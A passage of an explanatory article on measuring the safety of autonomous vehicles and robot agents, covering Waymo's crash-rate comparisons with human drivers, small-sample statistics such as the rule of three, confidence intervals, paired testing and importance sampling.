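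In San Francisco, the two studies used very different groups of human drivers. Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city, but the Institute compared them with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. It found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for those drivers, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark would be about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from the denser streets in Waymo's comparison. If so, the Institute's 35% figure understates how well Waymo did against human drivers on similar streets.

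The Institute found an 81% reduction in injury crashes across all cities, close to Waymo's 82%. Because the two methods adjust opposite sides of the same mismatch, their agreement makes it less likely that either correction created the result.

### One fleet, three answers

The Institute's counts depend heavily on how a crash is defined. Each row of this table uses the same Waymo cars, 50 million miles and human rate of 4.06.

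| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash in the cleaned federal data | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The comparison in the first row is unfair because the human rate includes only crashes that the police recorded, and more than half of all US crashes are never reported to them. The arithmetic is correct, though, and anyone could get a similar result by dividing the number of publicly reported crashes by the public mileage. The difference between the last two rows is a matter of judgement, and the Institute chose the row less favourable to Waymo.

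Waymo says 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. It has no comparable figure for human drivers because few people report such minor collisions.

The 41% figure rightly excludes collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because a car can kill a person while its own speed hardly changes.

Writers describing the results often overlook these distinctions. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, write that Waymo claims over 90% fewer collisions than humans. Waymo's overall reduction is that large for serious-injury crashes, but not for all injury crashes or all collisions. Quartz (2026) describes the human drivers as "traveling identical routes", but they are drivers in the same counties, weighted by area.

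### Objections and replies

According to Quartz, analysts object that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The adjustment for location partly answers this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in the areas where it drives most. But it doesn't make the results apply elsewhere, since the data exclude freeways and none of the five cities gets much snow.

The adjustment also doesn't account for the time of day. People crash more often per mile late at night, but the human mileage data are yearly averages, so Waymo can't correct for this. In the Institute's data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's share is higher because it does more of its driving at night, the comparison makes Waymo look less safe relative to human drivers than it is.

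Weather may have the opposite effect, because a company can withdraw its cars when conditions become too difficult, while many people keep driving. The human crash record then includes miles driven in conditions that the fleet avoided. *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle flooding.

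Another objection is that the benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The Institute's researchers consider both comparisons legitimate, but caution that crashing less often than humans doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

A made-up example shows roughly how much this could matter. If impaired and distracted drivers covered 5% of the miles and accounted for a third of the crashed vehicles, excluding them would lower the human injury rate from 3.77 to about 2.65. Waymo's rate would then be 75% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower. This advantage would disappear only if the exclusions removed most of the crashes from the human benchmark.

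Waymo's cars are also newer than average, but this seems to explain very little of the difference in injury claims. Waymo cites an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering about 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021.

Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. Of the 64 driverless crashes in *Rise of the machines*, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes in occupied cars. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes. That is a fairly strong reply, since empty cars can't explain the drop in airbag deployments.

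Miles driven without passengers could still cancel some of the benefit by adding traffic. A robotaxi that replaces human driving would have to cover more than five miles for each mile replaced before injury crashes increased, but if it replaces a walk or a bus ride, almost every mile adds some risk. The net effect depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled, which crash records don't include. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by over 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic, but that figure doesn't follow from its crash rates.

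Readers who distrust figures that a company publishes about itself can repeat the calculation, because Waymo makes its crash list and mileage available for download. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to data from 56.7 million miles, was peer reviewed. The mileage still comes from Waymo, however, including the mileage the Institute used.

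Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that, according to the trade association NAMIC, insurers need credible data on claims, including causes and repair costs, before they can price automated miles differently from human-driven ones. For example, if a car crashed a third as often but cost three times as much to repair after each crash, insurers would spend the same amount on repairs.

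### Companies without a crash rate

The Institute also counted crashes for other companies, but it couldn't calculate their rates because they released little or no mileage.

| Company | Crashes in the cleaned data | "Yes" and "maybe" |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 |
| Others | 54 | 10 |

These totals include crashes with a supervising driver in the car. Without mileage, they don't show which company's cars crashed more often. The share of reported crashes serious enough to involve the police doesn't show this either. It was 35% for Cruise and 18% for Waymo, which could mean that Cruise's crashes were more severe or that it had fewer minor ones.

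Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The federal data are not enough to tell whether Cruise's crash rate until then was higher or lower than human drivers'.

The Institute wants companies to report their mileage every month, broken down by location and by whether a human was supervising. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to its order. It described the order as an early warning of defects, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

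A crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis likewise needs a count of driverless crashes and the driverless miles from the same places and months. Reports on driver-assistance systems, which Tesla and many other carmakers sell, can't replace these figures because a person supervises those systems and companies have to report only their more serious crashes.

The US order covers only US roads. It names the American operations of Chinese companies such as DiDi and Pony.ai, but its data can't be used to calculate a crash rate for their fleets in China. It probably also excludes sidewalk delivery robots, because it applies to vehicles developed mainly for public roads. The federal crash data might therefore have no record of a delivery robot knocking over a pedestrian.

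### Harm without a crash

A driverless car can endanger people without crashing. In July 2026, the US Department of Transportation told developers to stop their cars from interfering with police cars, fire engines and ambulances. It warned that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

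If a driverless car blocks a fire engine for two minutes, the company has no crash to report, even if somebody dies in the fire. The trip's miles still count toward the fleet's total, so they slightly lower its crash rate. The same is true of a trip in which the car runs a red light without causing a crash.

The crash reports also leave out near misses. Some people who commented on the federal order asked NHTSA to widen it, but the agency said that requiring reports of near misses would increase the burden on companies. NHTSA relies partly on complaints and news reports to find problems that the crash reports don't cover.

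Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that the industry also overlooks how rides affect people. For example, a car could strand a passenger on an unlit road at night and still score perfectly on every measure in this section.

Collecting reports of incidents such as blocking an ambulance or running a red light would be useful, but it wouldn't allow a comparison with human drivers. Although police record crashes in every US state, nobody routinely counts how often people do these things per million miles. A driverless fleet could look worse than human drivers simply because cameras on every car record what it does.

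US regulators may start to address some of this. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. A separate entry on the Office of Management and Budget's website describes a planned rule in which NHTSA would choose measures to predict and track safety outcomes, but the entry doesn't commit the agency to counting events without a crash.

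## How many trials or miles does a safety claim need?

In the Insurance Institute's figures for Austin, a difference of one crash determined whether Waymo's rate was above or below the human rate. Any rate based on a handful of events is this sensitive to a single event. A test with no events has a similar problem. An agent that completes 96 simulated runs without touching anything has a measured collision rate of zero, but it shouldn't be expected to complete the next 10,000 without a collision.

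### The rule of three

Suppose the agent's true chance of a collision is $p$ per run, and the runs are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. To find how high $p$ could plausibly be, set this chance to 5% and solve:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

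If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, $n$ trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. This makes $3/n$ the upper limit at 95% confidence, a shortcut known as the rule of three. It is common in medicine, where a drug trial may find no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

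IndustryNav has 96 tasks, so an agent with no collisions on any of them could still have a true collision rate as high as 3/96, or about 3.1% of runs. In a warehouse where robots make 200 similar trips a day, that would be about six collisions a day. One collision in the 96 runs would raise the upper limit to just under 5%.

Rates near 50% are even less certain. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose robots, runs ten episodes per task and reports that, with so few, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. With 100 episodes, the uncertainty falls to about 10 points.

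### Deaths per mile

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

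A car exactly as safe as human drivers would pass this test only 5% of the time, and even a car with half the human death rate would pass about 22% of the time. The table gives the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for this test and two harder ones.

| What the miles have to establish | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The car is no worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
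| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The car is better than human drivers, if it is truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row comes from the formula

$$n = \lambda_c\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_h - \lambda_c}\right)^2$$

where $\lambda_h$ is the human rate and $\lambda_c$ is the car's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives a real improvement an 80% chance of showing up in the data.

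Demonstrating a small improvement takes so many miles because the difference has to be large compared with random variation. Over one billion miles, there would be about 11 deaths with human drivers and about 9 with a car that is 20% safer. Chance typically moves a count of 9 by about 3 in either direction, so a gap of 2 could easily be due to chance. Over 11 billion miles, the expected counts are about 124 and 99. Chance typically moves a count of 99 by only about 10, so a gap of 25 is hard to explain by chance.

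The formula squares the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the miles required. Showing that a car is 5% safer takes 215 billion miles.

### What fleets have driven since

In 2016 Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, nearly the distance in the first row. But the test in that row allows no deaths, and Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries. The 1.09 figure also includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. That rate changes over time. It was 1.73 in 1994 and 1.02 in early 2026. At 1.02, the distance required without a death rises to 294 million miles.

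Waymo has already driven farther than every distance the table lists for injuries. For deaths, it has driven about 2% of the 11 billion miles needed, and at its recent pace of 51 million miles a quarter, the rest would take over 50 years. But the 11 billion figure assumes that driverless cars cut deaths by only 20%. If they cut deaths by 80%, about as much as Waymo has cut injury crashes, roughly 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they beat the 1.09 rate, even if the fleet had two deaths over that distance. Waymo would reach 580 million miles in about a year and a half.

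Some critics think the original estimate was misleading. On a system-safety mailing list, the software researcher Derek Jones asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the estimate concerns what a company can show before anyone allows its cars on the road in large numbers. I think Strigini is right, and this is also why the estimate is a weaker argument against Waymo today, since its fleet is already large.

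### How wide is the interval?

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. For crashes, researchers usually assume a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, so with $x$ crashes in $m$ miles, the 95% interval is approximately

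$$\frac{x \pm 1.96\sqrt{x}}{m}$$

The Insurance Institute counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, here 8, so the 95% interval is 64 ± 15.7, or about 48 to 80 crashes. An exact calculation gives 49 to 82, which is 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles. The whole range is well below the human rate of 4.06 per million.

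Rarer outcomes have wider intervals relative to their counts because the margin divided by the count $x$ is $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. This approximation is poor below about 30 events, so the next table uses exact intervals.

| Waymo crashes | Count | 95% interval for the expected count | Relative to the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, 271 million miles | 182 | 157 to 210 | −14% to +16% |
| Insurance Institute's count, 50 million miles | 64 | 49 to 82 | −23% to +28% |
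| Serious injury or death, 271 million miles | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | −79% to +192% |

The true rate of serious-injury crashes could be almost three times the measured rate, but even then it would be about 85% below the human benchmark. A difference this large can support a firm conclusion even when the interval is wide.

More data on human drivers would hardly narrow these intervals. Waymo recalculated an earlier comparison with different amounts of human driving and found that the interval barely changed once the human data exceeded 100 million miles. Nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the small number of driverless crashes. The intervals also account only for chance, not for uncertainty about the benchmark, such as how many human crashes go unreported.

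### A thousand steps are not a thousand trials

All of these formulas assume independent trials. Time steps within an episode aren't independent, because an agent pressed against a wall at one step will probably still be there at the next. Similarly, Salako and Muhammad (2026) write in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that independence is "only approximate, at best" for the successive decisions of a driverless car's safety monitor.

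The robot in the second section's worked example had 15 collision steps in 1,000, a rate of 1.5%. Treating the steps as independent trials gives an interval of about 0.7% to 2.3%. But 12 of the 15 collision steps came from one long press against a wall, and eight of the ten episodes had no contact. Treating each episode's rate as one observation gives an interval of zero to about 4.2%. This interval is much closer to the truth, although ten episodes are too few to make it reliable. The 1,000 steps provide about as much information here as 100 independent steps would.

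Episodes can be related too. IndustryNav's 96 tasks take place in 24 warehouses, and an agent that misjudges one type of rack may hit it on all four routes in the same building. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives the general rule that claims about unfamiliar objects depend on the number of objects, not the number of attempts. By the same reasoning, the 96 tasks count as only 24 trials for a claim about new warehouses. An agent that had no collisions in any of the 24 could still have them in up to about 12% of similar warehouses.

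### Running two agents on the same episodes

Comparing two agents takes fewer episodes if both attempt the same ones. Suppose each agent runs 100 episodes, and agent A has contact in 20 and agent B in 12. If each agent ran different episodes, the difference would be 8 percentage points, give or take 10, and B might just have had easier routes.

Now suppose the episodes were the same, and the results were as follows:

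| | B had contact | B had no contact |
|---|---|---|
| **A had contact** | 10 | 10 |
| **A had no contact** | 2 | 78 |

The 88 episodes in which both agents had the same result don't help show which one is better. In the other 12, only A had contact in ten and only B in two. If the agents were equally good, each of these 12 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. This comparison is called McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results. Pairing the episodes also reduces the margin of error on the 8-point difference from 10 points to 6.6.

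*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives 57 matched pairs as the number needed to detect a 20-point difference between two agents. With separate episodes and rates near 50%, each agent would need about 94 episodes. The reduction from matching depends on how often the agents agree, and it disappears if their results on the same episode are unrelated.

Episodes can be hard to pair exactly. *ChunkTrust* (2026) compared two versions of a robot-control program on 2,000 episodes each, but the simulator couldn't always build the intended scene, so only 1,240 episodes matched exactly. The gain in success rate was 7.6 points on the matched episodes (interval 5.1 to 10.1) and 6.8 points on all 2,000 (interval 3.8 to 10.0). The second interval is wider partly because the researchers treated the 50 tasks as the independent units. When obstacles move, as in IndustryNav, two episodes can differ even if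 they start the same way.

### Choosing dangerous scenarios

Pairing doesn't help much when collisions are so rare that neither agent has any. As *Safe Start* (2026) explains, an ordinary random sample will then most likely contain no events at all, and an estimate of zero doesn't even show the order of magnitude. Testers therefore make dangerous situations more common than they are in real life. The collision rate in such a test is too high, but a method called importance sampling can convert it back:

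$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, I_i$$

Here $P(x_i)$ is how likely scenario $x_i$ is in ordinary traffic, $q(x_i)$ is how likely it is in the test, and $I_i$ is 1 if the agent crashes and 0 if it doesn't. A crash in a scenario that is 500 times as common in the test as on the road counts as 1/500 of a crash.

Suppose a car gets cut off dangerously on one trip in 1,000 in ordinary traffic, and the tester makes this happen on 500 of 1,000 simulated trips. The car crashes on 50 of those and on none of the others, so the raw crash rate is 5%. To correct for the extra cut-offs, each crash is weighted by the cut-off rate in ordinary traffic divided by the rate in the simulation, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated crash rate for ordinary traffic is then 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or one crash in 10,000 trips. The raw rate is 500 times higher than this estimate. Without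 the extra cut-offs, the tester would have needed about 500,000 trips to see 50 crashes.

The weak point is the 500 ordinary trips, each with a weight of about 2. A single crash among them would have raised the estimate from 0.01% to 0.21%. By the rule of three, 500 trips without a crash can't rule out a crash rate of 0.6% on ordinary trips, which is 60 times the whole estimate. The method works well only if the tester has guessed correctly where the danger is.

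*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) adds two conditions. Every scenario that can occur must have some chance of appearing in the test, because weights cannot correct for a scenario that never appears. The result also holds only for the pool of scenarios the tester started from, which may differ from real use. Betschinske and colleagues describe a simpler approach, in which companies pick especially demanding roads for their test drives, but without such weights it is hard to tell how many miles of ordinary driving those test miles represent.

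### A thousand times the human crash rate

An October 2026 study from the University of Michigan, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used importance sampling to test Autoware.Universe, a free self-driving program. The researchers built simulated traffic in which human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real Michigan figure of 3.00. Then, at risky moments, they made one nearby vehicle much more likely to do something dangerous, and recorded the weights needed to correct the crash estimate for this change.

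About 3,500 laps of a simulated test town gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 332 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. Simulated traffic at its normal level of danger would have been enough to reveal a rate this high, but testing a car with a crash rate near the human one would have taken millions of miles without the method.

The same program was also tested on 14 driving skills in selected scenarios. It had no collisions for six of the skills, but it crashed in 79% of runs where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. The test is meant to check for skills, and the 79% shows that the program lacks this one. It doesn't show how often the program would hit such pedestrians on a real street because, as Part I of the study explains, the test leaves out encounters that need little or no reaction and draws more cases from the riskiest ones, without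 reweighting the results to correct for this.

A Tesla with driver-assistance software passed all ten cases the researchers tried on a real track. Passing ten trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on such cases. The researchers present these runs only as a demonstration.

The crash rate of 3.01 per thousand miles depends on the simulated traffic being realistic, since the weights come from it. The researchers tuned how often simulated drivers overlook a neighbouring car until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics, but this doesn't guarantee that the moments before each crash are realistic. They also gave the program the exact positions of all other road users, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by failing to detect one.

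### After a software update

During the Michigan tests, the program got stuck in a roundabout, and its developers fixed the fault. After a change like that, the old results apply to an earlier version of the program. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that every new version needs some road testing. It especially questions reusing earlier evidence for machine-learning software, because nobody can fully explain what a change has altered.

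Taken literally, this would make the 275-million-mile test impossible for a company that updates its cars every few months. A version that lasted one quarter would cover about 51 million miles, less than a fifth of the distance. Changes in the rate of injury crashes are easier to detect because these crashes are more common. Waymo currently has about 34 of them in 51 million miles, so a version that doubled the rate would be noticeable within a quarter.

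Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, arguing that smaller portions would have less statistical power and that recent miles make up most of the total. It relies on separate tests to approve each new version. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but a cumulative rate is slow to reveal a decline in safety, as the previous section showed.

When operating conditions change, an assessor can give old evidence partial credit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much credit to give if the assessor is fairly sure that the new conditions are no more dangerous. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving with the same software, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count as about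 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about summer.

The method does not yet cover software updates, where that doubt could be larger. A developer can reduce the doubt by running the old and new versions on the same simulated scenarios and examining every case where only the new one crashes.
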